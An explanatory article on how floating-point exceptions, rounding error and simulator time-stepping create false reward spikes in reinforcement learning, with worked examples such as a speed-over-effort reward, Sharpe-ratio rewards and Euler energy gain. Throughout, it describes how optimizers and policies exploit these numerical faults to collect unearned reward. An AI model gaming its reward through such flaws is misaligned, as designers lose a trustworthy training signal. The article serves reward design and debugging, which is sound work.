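# Floating-point errors as a source of false extreme rewards in reinforcement learning

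## What are NaN, infinity and rounding error, and why do they matter to a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Computers calculate the reward with floating-point numbers, the usual way of storing fractions and very large or very small quantities in a fixed amount of memory. Floating-point arithmetic is approximate and has a limited range. This usually doesn't matter, but occasionally a calculation overflows to infinity, produces the special value NaN ("not a number"), or returns a number that looks normal although nearly all its digits are wrong. When that happens in a reward calculation, the program can receive an enormous score for behaviour that deserves none. A false reward spike is a very high reward caused by the arithmetic, or by the way a simulator divides time into steps,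 rather than by the behaviour the designer wanted.

### Reward, policy and optimizer

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner, such as the control program of a simulated robot. At every step it receives a description of the current state, outputs an action and gets back a reward, a single number that the designer's code computes. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, today usually a neural network. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal roughly as getting as much reward as it can over the long run. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Some optimizers change the network's weights slightly to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Evolutionary optimizers keep the best-scoring policies and create variations of them.

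Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot to travel fast without wasting effort. A natural choice is the efficiency reward r = v / E, where v is the speed and E is the sum of the squared motor torques. The code computes the speed as v = (x_new − x_old) / dt, from two successive positions and the length dt of a time step. The formula gives sensible scores to every gait the designer is likely to think of, but when E is close to zero, even a tiny v can produce a very large reward.

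A person testing this code will probably try a few dozen plausible walks. Suppose the formula goes wrong in one state out of a million. A hundred random test inputs have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the fault, while a training run of ten million steps will trigger it about ten times by chance. If the faulty state gives a high reward, the optimizer shifts the policy towards it, and the policy visits it more often.

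Research on software testing gives some idea of how much a directed search improves on chance. Only a small subset of inputs causes large floating-point errors, as Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematically-Guided Detection of Floating-Point Errors*. On one function from the GNU Scientific Library, the best earlier tool tried about 2,860 numbers between −100 and 100 without finding an input that caused a large error, and running it a hundred times longer did not help. Tan and colleagues wrote an equation that holds where the error becomes extremely large and solved it with Newton's method, which approaches a solution in a few steps. Across 88 library functions, their tool found 89 bugs in 44 functions, compared with 48 bugs in 29 functions for the earlier tool.

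A reinforcement-learning optimizer has no such equation. The closer parallel is XScope, a tool presented in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Repo* (2022). XScope treats a function that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) as a black box and applies Bayesian optimization, a method that chooses each new trial based on earlier results, until it finds inputs that produce NaN or infinity. The parallel is loose because XScope is designed to find faults, while a policy reaches one only if random exploration lands there or the reward rises along the way.

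But it does happen without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures for a high score. It reports that evolution sometimes amplifies and exploits edge cases and small flaws in physics simulators, often ones the researcher did not know about. Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", so the collection is good evidence that search finds such flaws but can't show how often it does.

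### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number is stored in a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. It has a sign, a string of significant digits (the significand) and an exponent. In binary, 12.375 is 1.100011 × 2³. The 32-bit format, float32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The leading 1 is implied, so it isn't stored, and this gives 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits.

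Almost all current processors follow one standard for this, IEEE 754, which the engineering association IEEE (2019) last revised in 2019. Three of its formats matter most for reward code:

| Format | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest finite value | Gap between neighbours just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 3 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| float32 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| float64 | 16 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 0.00000000000000022 |

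A computer has only finitely many bit patterns to represent infinitely many real numbers, so it must round most results. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, gives the common example of the decimal number 0.1, whose binary expansion never ends, and the computer stores a nearby number instead.

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers is called the ulp, short for unit in the last place. Each number has a fixed count of digits, so the ulp grows with the number's size, doubling at every power of two. In float32 it is about 0.00006 near 1,000 and about 0.001 near 10,000. It reaches 1 at 8,388,608 and 2 at 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a float32 counter that goes up by 1 never gets past that value. Near the largest float32 values, the ulp is about 2 × 10³¹.

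Rounding to the nearest representable number introduces an error of at most half an ulp (unit in the last place) per operation. This error is tiny relative to the number itself but may not be small in absolute terms.

### The five exceptions

Some arithmetic operations have no answer, or none that fits the format. William Kahan, the main architect of IEEE 754, called these cases arithmetic exceptions. Oracle's documentation quotes his definition, which says the operation "has no result that would be acceptable universally". The standard defines five kinds of exception and sets a default result for each.

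| Exception | When it arises | Example | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | No usefully definable result exists | 0 / 0 | NaN |
| Division by zero | A finite, non-zero number is divided by zero | 1 / 0 | Infinity, with the matching sign |
| Overflow | The result is larger than the largest finite value | 300 × 300 in float16 | Infinity |
| Underflow | A non-zero result is too close to zero for full precision | 0.0001 × 0.0001 in float16 | A tiny number with fewer digits, or zero (here zero) |
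| Inexact | The result needs more digits than the format has | 2 / 3 | The nearest floating-point number |

Goldberg uses limits to explain why 0/0 gives NaN but 1/0 gives infinity. As x approaches zero, (sin x)/x tends to 1 and (1 − cos x)/x tends to 0, although both have the form 0/0. Since a quotient of that form could have any value, the result is NaN. With 1/0, the size of the quotient grows without bound however the denominator approaches zero, so the result is infinity. Under the efficiency reward, a robot coasting forward with its motors off therefore earns infinity, and a robot lying still with its motors off earns NaN.

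Overflow gives infinity under the default rounding mode, round to nearest. If a program selects rounding toward zero instead, overflow gives the largest finite value, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in float32.

IEEE formats soften underflow by including subnormal numbers, which fill the space next to zero at reduced precision. Goldberg shows that when subnormals are available, x − y cannot be zero if x and y differ, so testing x ≠ y before dividing by x − y prevents division by zero. Some compiler settings and GPU modes replace subnormals with zero for speed, and the test then no longer guarantees a nonzero divisor.

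When a floating-point exception occurs, the IEEE 754 default is to return the result in the last column, raise a status flag and continue. The word "exception" misleads many programmers because they know it as something that stops a program. The flag stays raised until the program clears it, but it has no effect unless the program reads it. IBM's *Detecting and trapping floating-point exceptions* warns that the results from that point on "may not be what you expect". Languages and libraries also differ in how they respond. Plain Python stops with an error when a program divides a float by zero, but NumPy, the numerical library used for much reward code, prints a warning and continues.

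In *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX*, Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) examined 115 GPU programs and found 22 unhandled floating-point exceptions, including NaNs, infinities and divisions by zero.

Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. Dividing 0 by 0 produces a "quiet" NaN, which passes through later additions and multiplications without raising a new exception. Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a guide for users of a popular reinforcement-learning library, explains that the bad values don't crash the training run but spread until the whole model is corrupted. The guide is less reliable on definitions. It says that 0/0 gives a "signaling" NaN, a separate type that raises an exception whenever arithmetic touches it, but under the standard 0/0 is an invalid operation that gives a quiet NaN. It also says that division by zero is the only exception a system signals,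 but a conforming system signals all five exceptions in the standard.

Infinity, unlike NaN, can disappear during a calculation, because any finite number divided by infinity is zero. In float32, x / (x² + 1) at x = 10²⁰ comes out as exactly 0 because x² overflows to infinity, while the true value is about 10⁻²⁰. This error is harmless by itself, but later dividing a nonzero number by the result would give infinity.

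### Comparisons with NaN

Positive infinity is greater than every finite value, and two positive infinities are equal. The IEEE floating-point standard classes every comparison that involves a NaN as "unordered", even the comparison of a NaN with itself. If r is NaN, then r < 5, r > 5, r ≤ 5, r ≥ 5 and r = r are all false. Only "not equal" comparisons are true, so programmers can detect a NaN by testing whether r ≠ r.

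NaN doesn't follow the usual rules for inequalities. For real numbers, "not less than 5" means the same as "at least 5", but for NaN the first is true and the second is false. Two programmers can therefore write tests that look equivalent and get opposite results. Goldberg gives the example of a loop that repeats until x ≥ 100, which never ends if x becomes NaN. Whether a NaN reward can be selected as the highest score likewise depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison.

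### Catastrophic cancellation

Rounding errors normally affect only the last digit of a number, where they do little damage. But in catastrophic cancellation, subtracting two nearly equal rounded numbers cancels their correct leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error.

Goldberg uses three-digit decimal arithmetic to show how subtraction can expose earlier rounding errors. His example computes b² − 4ac with b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The exact value of b² is 11.1556, which rounds to 11.2, and the exact value of 4ac is 11.1264, which rounds to 11.1. Subtracting the rounded values gives 0.1, more than three times the correct answer of 0.0292. The error comes from rounding the two products, since 11.2 − 11.1 is exactly 0.1. If 11.2 and 11.1 had been exact values, the subtraction would have been harmless, a case Goldberg calls benign.

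Using more digits reduces the rounding error but doesn't eliminate it. Tan and colleagues compute sin(x) − 0.4 in float64 at x = 0.411516846067, where the sine is almost exactly 0.4. An error in about the sixteenth digit of the sine becomes a relative error of 7 parts in 100,000 in the difference. The subtraction magnifies the relative error by a factor equal to the size of the sine divided by the size of the difference. This factor grows without limit as x approaches the point where sin(x) = 0.4.

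No exception marks any of this except inexact, and inexact is no help: as Oracle notes, most floating-point operations raise it.

### Three forms of bad reward

The efficiency reward shows how these faults reach an optimizer. Suppose the robot coasts at 1 metre per second, all arithmetic is in float32, and the policy shrinks the torque of the robot's single motor towards zero. At a torque of 10⁻¹⁵, E is 10⁻³⁰ and the reward is 10³⁰. This reward is enormous but finite, so a check for NaN and infinity does not catch it.

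At a torque of 10⁻²⁰, E is 10⁻⁴⁰, the quotient exceeds the float32 limit, and the reward overflows to infinity. At 10⁻²⁵, the squared torque underflows to zero, and dividing by it makes the reward infinite. If the robot is also standing still, the reward is NaN. These non-finite rewards are easy to detect with one test per step, but code that handles one correctly may mishandle the other, because infinity is greater than every finite score, while a test of whether NaN is greater than any score returns false.

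A reward computed from corrupted values is much harder to notice when it looks ordinary. Suppose the robot has walked 10 kilometres from the origin, where neighbouring float32 positions are about 0.00098 metres apart, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.001 seconds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second should gain 0.0005 metres per step. That is slightly more than half a gap, so the new position rounds up to the next float32 value, and (x_new − x_old) / dt gives 0.98 metres per second, nearly twice the true speed. At 0.48 metres per second, the position rounds back down to its old value and the computed speed is zero.

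NaN can be just as hard to detect. If the code deducts a penalty whenever a joint force exceeds some limit, a force of NaN makes the comparison false, and the robot keeps its full reward. Testing the reward for non-finite values or capping its size won't catch these cases, because a robot could have earned the same reward without the error.

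## Which formulas in reward code produce extreme values?

Division is the most obvious risk, because a quotient grows without limit as its denominator shrinks toward zero. Logarithms, exponentials, inverse trigonometric functions and long sums also have dangerous inputs. Subtraction rarely gives an extreme value by itself, but it can leave a small rounding error that a later operation magnifies. The efficiency reward r = v / E involves both a subtraction and a division.

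### The efficiency reward in numbers

For example, a reward function might divide a robot's speed v by its effort E. The robot has one motor, and the simulator uses float32 with a time step of dt = 0.01 seconds. The code computes v as (x_new − x_old) / dt and E as the square of the torque. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second with E = 10 earns 0.1 per step. In 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, it covers 10 metres and earns 100.

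Now suppose the robot stands at x = 10 metres and applies almost no torque. Neighbouring float32 numbers between 8 and 16 are 2⁻²⁰ apart, so one ulp (the gap between neighbours) is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres. If the stored position increases by one ulp, the code divides that change by 0.01 seconds and gets a speed of 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ metres per second. At E = 10, the reward would be about 10⁻⁵. But with a torque of 10⁻⁶, E is 10⁻¹² and the reward is 9.5 × 10⁷, roughly 950 million times the reward for a step of normal walking.

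| Torque | E in float32 | Speed v (m/s) | Reward v / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻²³ | 0 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Infinity |
| 10⁻²³ | 0 | 0 | NaN |
| 10²⁰ | Infinity | 1 | 0 |

A position that jitters both ways will sometimes move back by one ulp. At the same torque, that step earns −9.5 × 10⁷, which cancels the reward from a forward step. But the policy controls the torque. If it could predict the backward steps and apply a torque of 0.001 on them, the penalty for each would be only about 95. A robot that moves forward by one ulp on every step doesn't need to predict backward steps. After 1,000 steps, it has moved less than a millimetre and collected a reward of 9.5 × 10¹⁰.

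At any fixed positive speed, halving the torque quadruples the reward. The optimizer can therefore reach extreme rewards by gradually reducing the torque, without random exploration first landing on a value like 10⁻⁶.

In float32, the square of any torque below about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ underflows to zero, because the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and anything below half of that rounds to zero. On hardware that replaces subnormal numbers with zero, the torque limit rises to about 10⁻¹⁹. Dividing by this zero gives a reward of infinity if the agent creeps forward and minus infinity if it creeps backward. A torque of exactly zero has the same effect and is much easier to reach, for instance when the simulator ignores commands below some threshold.

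Torques above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflow to infinity when the code squares them, so the reward is zero for any finite speed. This is almost correct, since the true quotient at 1 metre per second and a torque of 10²⁰ is 10⁻⁴⁰, and a reward of zero gives the optimizer no incentive to produce such torques. The simulation has usually already broken down when torques are this large. If the speed is also infinite, the code divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN.

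Float64 makes the jitter much smaller but does not change the division. One ulp at 10 metres is then 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, which the code converts to a speed of 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second. At a torque of 10⁻⁶ the reward is 0.18, which is still higher than the reward for actual walking, and at 10⁻⁷ it is 18.

### Why standard benchmarks are safer

Widely used locomotion tasks compute the same two quantities but subtract one from the other. In the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, a standard benchmark task with a four-legged robot, the forward reward is the torso's displacement divided by the time step, and the control cost is 0.5 times the sum of the eight squared actions. Each action lies between −1 and 1, so the control cost can't exceed 4 per step, and switching the motors off can't reduce it by more than that. For the jitter in the example, with v = 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ and a torque of 10⁻⁶, the forward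 reward minus the control cost is 0.000095.

*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from NVIDIA's robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, defines reward terms with the same form as E. One sums the squared joint accelerations so that a designer can penalize jerky movement. This sum is harmless as a penalty when it is near zero, and becomes dangerous only if someone divides by it. Dividing is tempting because a quotient has no weight to tune.

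### Cancellation gets worse with distance

The ulp doubles at every power of two, so the smallest speed that the code can register depends on where the robot is. These are the float32 values for dt = 0.01 seconds:

| Position x | One ulp (m) | Speed it reads as (m/s) | Reward at a torque of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.00000095 | 0.000095 | 9.5 × 10⁷ |
| 100 m | 0.0000076 | 0.00076 | 7.6 × 10⁸ |
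| 1,000 m | 0.000061 | 0.0061 | 6.1 × 10⁹ |
| 10,000 m | 0.00098 | 0.098 | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |

At 10,000 metres, a one-ulp change in position produces a computed speed of about 0.1 metres per second, a tenth of walking speed. The robot no longer needs a tiny torque to get a falsely high reward. A torque of 0.1 gives E = 0.01 and a reward of 9.8, which is 98 times the reward for actually walking.

The recommended maximum distance from the origin depends on the application. *Large world coordinates*, a page in the Godot game engine's manual, recommends that first-person 3D games using float32 stay within about 4,096 metres of the origin. Robot simulations seem to need a tighter limit. In the NVIDIA forum thread *In Isaac Sim, Iw_hub robot not moves smoothly*, raman.jeyakumar described a warehouse robot that worked near the origin but became unstable about 32 kilometres away. The reply explained that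 the physics engine, PhysX, calculates in float32, and gave 500 metres as a rule of thumb for reliable physics.

Few simulated robots walk very far from the origin. An episode of *Ant* lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds by default, so a robot running at 5 metres per second would finish 250 metres from its start. But simulators that run on graphics processors often place thousands of copies of a task in one large world, and the copies at the edge of the grid start far from the origin. With 4,096 copies in square cells 10 metres wide, the grid is 640 metres across. In *Different results based on environment spacing*, aart.stuurman reported that identical simulations in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym gave different results in different cells, and that the differences disappeared when the spacing was zero. NVIDIA replied that small differences were due to float32 and should not typically be a problem for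 reinforcement learning. That is reasonable if the reward subtracts effort, but dividing by effort can turn the same small differences into enormous scores.

Reward code can also create large numbers when the robot is close to the origin. The robotics library Rofunc includes NVIDIA's Isaac Gym version of the Ant task, which measures progress towards a target 1,000 metres away. At each step, the code computes a "potential", which is the negative of the distance to the target divided by the time step dt. The progress reward is the new potential minus the old one, which mathematically equals the speed towards the target. But with dt = 0.01, both potentials start near −100,000, where float32 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so the reward can measure speed only in steps of 0.0078 metres per second. Subtracting the robot's successive positions before dividing by dt would make these steps more than a thousand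 times smaller during the robot's first metre of travel.

This does no damage in the Ant task because the code subtracts the energy costs from the reward. Walking at 1 metre per second earns 1 per step, and staying upright earns another 0.5. If a designer instead divided the progress term by E, one rounding step at a torque of 10⁻⁶ would earn 7.8 × 10⁹.

### Other risky formulas

Several other common formulas have inputs at which they give an extreme or invalid result.

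| Formula | Input that triggers the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / distance | The robot reaches the target | Very large, then infinity |
| score / baseline | The baseline is close to zero | Very large, with either sign |
| mean / standard deviation | All the values are equal, or nearly so | Very large, infinity or NaN |
| log(x) | x is zero or negative | Minus infinity at zero, NaN below it |
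| exp(x) in float32 | x is above about 88.7 | Infinity |
| arccos(a · b) for unit vectors | The vectors are parallel and a · b rounds to just above 1 | NaN |
| A running total in float16 | The total reaches 2,048 and each reward is 1 | The total stops growing |

### Inverse distances and baselines

A designer who wants a robot to reach a target may write the reward as 1 / distance. This formula produces its most extreme values at the target, which is where optimization drives the robot. The reward is 100 at a distance of 0.01, 10,000 at 0.0001, and infinite at exactly zero. Very close to the target, the computed distance is the difference between two nearly equal positions and consists largely of rounding error, so that error determines how large a reward the robot gets.

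MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* describes a task in which a simulated hand turns a cube to a required orientation. The main reward is 1 / (rotation distance + 0.1), and the added 0.1 caps this term at 10. The term is 9.09 at a distance of 0.01 radians and 9.99 at 0.0001 radians, so reducing the distance from 0.01 radians to zero adds less than one point.

Dividing a score by a baseline is risky when the baseline can approach zero. For example, a reward that divides a robot's speed by a target speed can fail when the target is zero. In *custom setter for TargetWalkingSpeed*, a code change by the game-engine company Unity to its walking example, the program draws random target speeds from a range that starts at 0.1 and tests the speed-matching reward for NaN.

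A formula can also produce extreme values in exact arithmetic, with no help from rounding. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) deals with language models that should answer a question only if their chance q of being right is above a given threshold p. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p / (1 − p). The expected reward for answering is

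q − (1 − q) · p / (1 − p) = (q − p) / (1 − p),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than p, as intended. But the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at p = 0.9, 99 at p = 0.99 and 999 at p = 0.999. The paper explains that groups of answers with high thresholds can then dominate the training updates and destabilize training. Float32 adds a fault of its own, because it rounds p = 0.99999999 to 1 and the penalty becomes infinite. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − p removes the denominator and keeps the break-even point at q = p.

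### Dividing by a standard deviation

The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance, is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. It favours steady gains over volatile ones. When it is used as the reward for a trading program, the formula divides by zero if the gains are perfectly steady.

TensorTrade, an open-source library for training trading agents, computes the Sharpe ratio as (mean − risk-free rate) / (standard deviation + 10⁻⁹), using changes in the account's net worth as the returns. The small constant prevents division by zero, but it also determines how large the reward is when the standard deviation is zero. At the default risk-free rate of zero, an account that has gained exactly one dollar at every step since the start gets a reward of one billion, while an account that gains a dollar on average with a standard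 deviation of 20 dollars gets 0.05. To get the billion, an agent would need a source of perfectly regular gains, such as a simulated deposit that pays a fixed amount per step. An account that never trades gets 0 at the default rate, but −10 million if the user sets the rate to 0.01.

Rounding can also produce a nonzero standard deviation when the true value is zero. The trading platform NautilusTrader has a test in which ten returns of 0.01 must give a Sharpe ratio of NaN. Adding these ten numbers one after another in float64 gives 0.09999999999999999 instead of 0.1. The computed mean is one ulp too low, the standard deviation is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁵. A program that calculates this way and checks only for a standard deviation of exactly zero will miss this case.

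Many training algorithms also divide rewards by their standard deviation after the reward function has run, to bring them to a common scale. In *Divide by zero*, pedronahum reported a problem with this step in code for Augmented Random Search, an algorithm that tries random changes to a policy and keeps what works. On very hard tasks, every early attempt may score zero, so the standard deviation is also zero and the code divides zero by zero.

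Adding a constant to the denominator doesn't help if the standard deviation is undefined. Lightrun's *NaN's if a single observation is sampled from PPO's rollout_buffer* reproduces a bug report about the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The code added 10⁻⁸ to the standard deviation, but the sample standard deviation of a batch of one is NaN, and NaN plus 10⁻⁸ is still NaN. TensorTrade's formula has the same problem until the account has at least two recorded returns.

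Normalizing can also turn a trivial difference into a large one. *R1-Reward* (2025), a paper on training reward models, gives the example of a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single reward of 0. After normalization the 0 becomes about −16, which the paper names as a possible cause of instability. When all but one of n rewards are equal, the remaining one is always √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, however small the original difference. If the 0 were instead 0.99999994, the float32 number just below 1, it would also become about −16. Adding 10⁻⁸ to the denominator would only reduce this to about −4.3, so one rounding error could still look like a serious mistake by the agent.

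### Logarithms and exponentials

Logarithms of positive numbers are rarely extreme. Even the smallest positive float32 number has a natural logarithm of about −103. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the logarithm of a negative number is NaN.

TorchTrade, another library for trading agents, uses the logarithm of the ratio of the new account value to the old one as its default reward, and returns −10 if the account goes bankrupt. Its guide, *Reward Functions*, also gives three examples of custom rewards. The first two check only whether the old value is zero or negative. If the new value is exactly zero, they take the logarithm of zero and the reward is minus infinity. If losses on borrowed money push the new value below zero, the reward is NaN. The third example checks both values.

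If a designer rewards accuracy with −log(error), an error that rounds to zero earns a reward of plus infinity. This is worse than a reward of minus infinity, because the optimizer will pursue it instead of avoiding it.

Exponentials overflow at small inputs. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits as 11.0 in float16, 88.7 in float32 and 710 in float64. A reward of exp(10v), meant to encourage a high speed v, would overflow in float32 at just under 9 metres per second.

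More often the exponential is in the training algorithm, where it multiplies the reward signal. Many algorithms learn from actions that an older version of the policy chose. To correct for this, they weight each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, usually computed as exp(new log-probability − old log-probability). *R1-Reward* warns that this expression can overflow and crash training. Even an ordinary action can cause the overflow. If both policies choose a torque from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their means are 0.14 apart, the ratio for an action at the new mean is exp(98), which is infinite in float32.

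*SACn* (2025), which extends the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm to learn from several steps at once, measured these ratios at six points during training and averaged them over five runs. Some were infinite in float32. According to the paper, large finite ratios are also a problem because scaling them down can leave the other samples with almost no weight.

Underflow in an exponential is usually less serious. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) examines a language-model component whose exponentials become zero when their input falls below about −103 in float32. Preventing the underflow did not change the models' scores on standard benchmarks. In a reward such as exp(−100 d²), where d is the distance to a target in metres, underflow gives a robot more than about 1.02 metres away a reward of exactly zero instead of a negligible positive number.

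An exponential that underflows to zero can produce an extreme value if later code takes its logarithm or divides by it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that log(exp(x)) should return x, but returns minus infinity if exp(x) underflows. In float32, this happens at x = −110, while x = 89 gives plus infinity. Code that combines several scores by taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials can avoid the overflow by subtracting the largest score first and adding it back at the end.

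### Angles from a dot product

A designer may reward a robot for facing the right way by computing the angle between two unit vectors as the arccosine of their dot product. The dot product of parallel unit vectors should be exactly 1, but rounding can push it slightly above 1. No real angle has a cosine greater than 1, so the arccosine returns NaN. Like 1 / distance, this formula fails at the pose the designer wants.

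A user of the Python library Vector got NaN when measuring the angle between a vector and an identical copy. The bug report, *deltaangle between identical vectors return nan*, traces the fault to the argument of the arccosine, which the developers agreed to limit to the range from −1 to 1.

Values just below 1 cause a different problem because the largest float32 number below 1 has an arccosine of about 0.000345 radians. The computed angle is therefore either zero or at least that large, so a reward of 1 / angle would jump from about 2,900 to infinity.

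The slope of the arccosine also becomes infinite at 1, which matters when the training program differentiates through the formula to decide how to change the policy. In *Numerically stable acos dot product derivative?*, a question on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, a user whose cost function included such an angle reported NaNs during training and suspected this slope was the cause. The reward can then be an ordinary number while the update computed from it is NaN.

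### Sums in low precision

Float16 saves memory and time, but its narrow range makes the efficiency reward fail at much less extreme torques. A torque of 256 squares to 65,536, which is just past the largest finite value and overflows. A torque of 10⁻⁴ squares to zero, whereas in float32 the square stays nonzero down to a torque of about 10⁻²³. Because the reward divides by the squared torque, a robot could get an infinite reward just by relaxing its motor.

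Errors in running totals are harder to notice. Above 2,048, neighbouring float16 numbers are 2 apart, so a total that grows by 1 per step stops at 2,048. The honest walker from the example earns 0.1 per step, so its total stops at 256, where the next number up is 256.25 and adding 0.1 rounds back to 256. Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar figure from theory. Their guaranteed error bound for a float16 sum is too loose to be useful beyond about 2,048 terms, though they note that it is pessimistic because rounding errors usually cancel in part.

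Rounding in a large total can also favour some behaviour over others. In half precision, representable numbers near 5,000 are 4 apart. Adding a bonus of 3 to a total of 5,000 therefore gives 5,004, while subtracting a penalty of 1 leaves the total unchanged. A robot that alternates between the two gains 4 from each pair instead of 2, and one that receives only the penalties loses nothing.

Float32 totals have the same weakness at much larger values. In the NVIDIA forum thread *"Rewards" in repetitive tests are clearly different*, DDPG7 posted episode totals of about 138 million from a robot-arm task. Float32 numbers of that size are 16 apart. At one point DDPG7 blamed float32 for results that changed from run to run, but then withdrew this and concluded that the simulator's GPU mode was the cause. The withdrawal makes sense because the episodes lasted about 511 steps and earned about 270,000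 per step on average, so a rounding error of up to 8 per addition would hardly show.

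## How do physics simulators create energy or motion that should not exist?

Even a reward formula with no numerical faults can reward motion that the simulator created by mistake. Simulators calculate motion in short time steps. If the steps are too long for how quickly the forces change, simulated bodies can gain energy they should not have, and a policy can keep gaining it by moving in ways that trigger the error.

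### Discretization error and rounding error

A simulator approximates continuous motion by calculating the forces at one moment, moving everything forward by one time step, and repeating. Discretization error is the difference between this stepwise motion and the continuous motion, and it would exist even on a computer with unlimited digits. Rounding error comes from the number format, so even a perfect stepping method would not remove it.

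Shorter time steps reduce discretization error but can increase rounding error, because each step adds a smaller change to the same position. In float32 with a step of 0.0001 seconds, if a robot is 10 metres from the origin and moves slower than about 0.005 metres per second, its stored position never changes. Using more digits reduces rounding error.

Discretization error, which comes from advancing the simulation in finite time steps, is usually far larger than floating-point rounding error. It can also grow from step to step until it causes a floating-point overflow.

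### How the explicit Euler method adds energy

The simplest stepping method is explicit Euler, which computes the new position and the new velocity from the old values of both. Take a mass of 1 kilogram on a frictionless spring that oscillates at ω radians per second. Each step computes

x_new = x + h · v
v_new = v − h · ω² · x

The energy of the mass and spring is ½(v² + ω²x²), and in reality it never changes. Putting the new values into this formula makes the mixed terms in x and v cancel, which leaves

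energy_new = (1 + (ωh)²) · energy

The factor is greater than 1 for every step length because each Euler step follows a tangent to the true path. That path is a circle in a plot of ωx against v, so the tangent always leads outside it.

With ω = 20 radians per second (about three swings per second) and h = 0.01 seconds, ωh is 0.2 and the energy grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. After 100 steps, or one second, the energy has grown about fifty-fold. A single float32 operation has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the discretization error per step is more than half a million times larger.

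| Step h | Energy factor per step | Energy after 1 s, from 1 J | Float32 overflow after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.04 | 50 J | 23 seconds |
| 0.001 s | 1.0004 | 1.49 J | 3.7 minutes |
| 0.0001 s | 1.000004 | 1.04 J | 37 minutes |

Switching to float64 doesn't change the growth and only delays the overflow, from 23 seconds to about three minutes at the longest step. The motion also becomes impossible well before the overflow. At h = 0.01, the mass is already moving faster than light after ten seconds, while all its values are still finite, and a reward for speed would have risen the whole time.

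Faster oscillations gain energy much more quickly. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of an oscillation at 2 radians per second grows by 4 percent in a second, while at 60 radians per second it grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³. Friction can hide the error if it removes at least as much energy per step as the method adds. A designer who watches slow, well-damped movements will therefore see nothing wrong.

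A small change to the method, called semi-implicit Euler, removes most of the problem. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. For the same spring and step, the energy swings by about 10 percent either way but does not grow. This is the default method in MuJoCo, a simulator that many robot-learning projects use. However, it is stable only when ωh is below 2. With h = 0.01, a spring at 210 radians per second has ωh = 2.1, so its energy grows about 3.5-fold per step and overflows float32 in 0.7 seconds.

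The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual suggests checking a model's total energy to detect integration errors. If the model has no motors, friction or contacts, any change in its energy is an integration error. According to the manual, the Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times per step, does much better on such models than the default method.

### Contact with the ground

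Many simulators treat contact as a stiff spring. They check for collisions only once per step, so a moving body can sink into the ground between checks. The simulator then pushes it out with a force that grows with the depth. A real spring returns only the energy that went into compressing it, but a simulated foot can arrive deep in the ground without having compressed anything, so the push out adds energy to the simulation.

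Suppose a foot of 0.1 kilograms hits the ground at 1 metre per second, the contact has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and the simulator uses semi-implicit Euler with a time step of 0.01 seconds. If the foot is at the surface at one step, it is 10 millimetres deep at the next. The contact force is then 100 newtons, which changes the foot's velocity by 10 metres per second over one step. The foot leaves the ground at 9 metres per second, and its kinetic energy rises from 0.05 to 4.05 joules. A perfectly elastic bounce would have returned it at 1 metre per second. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, the same foot leaves at 1.005 metres per second, an energy gain of 1 percent.

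The gain also depends on timing. If the long step ends when the foot is only 1 millimetre deep, the foot leaves at its original 1 metre per second. An optimizer can adjust a gait until the feet land at moments that produce a gain. The extra push raises the efficiency reward r = v / E in two ways, by increasing the speed v and by letting the motors stay almost idle, which keeps the effort E small.

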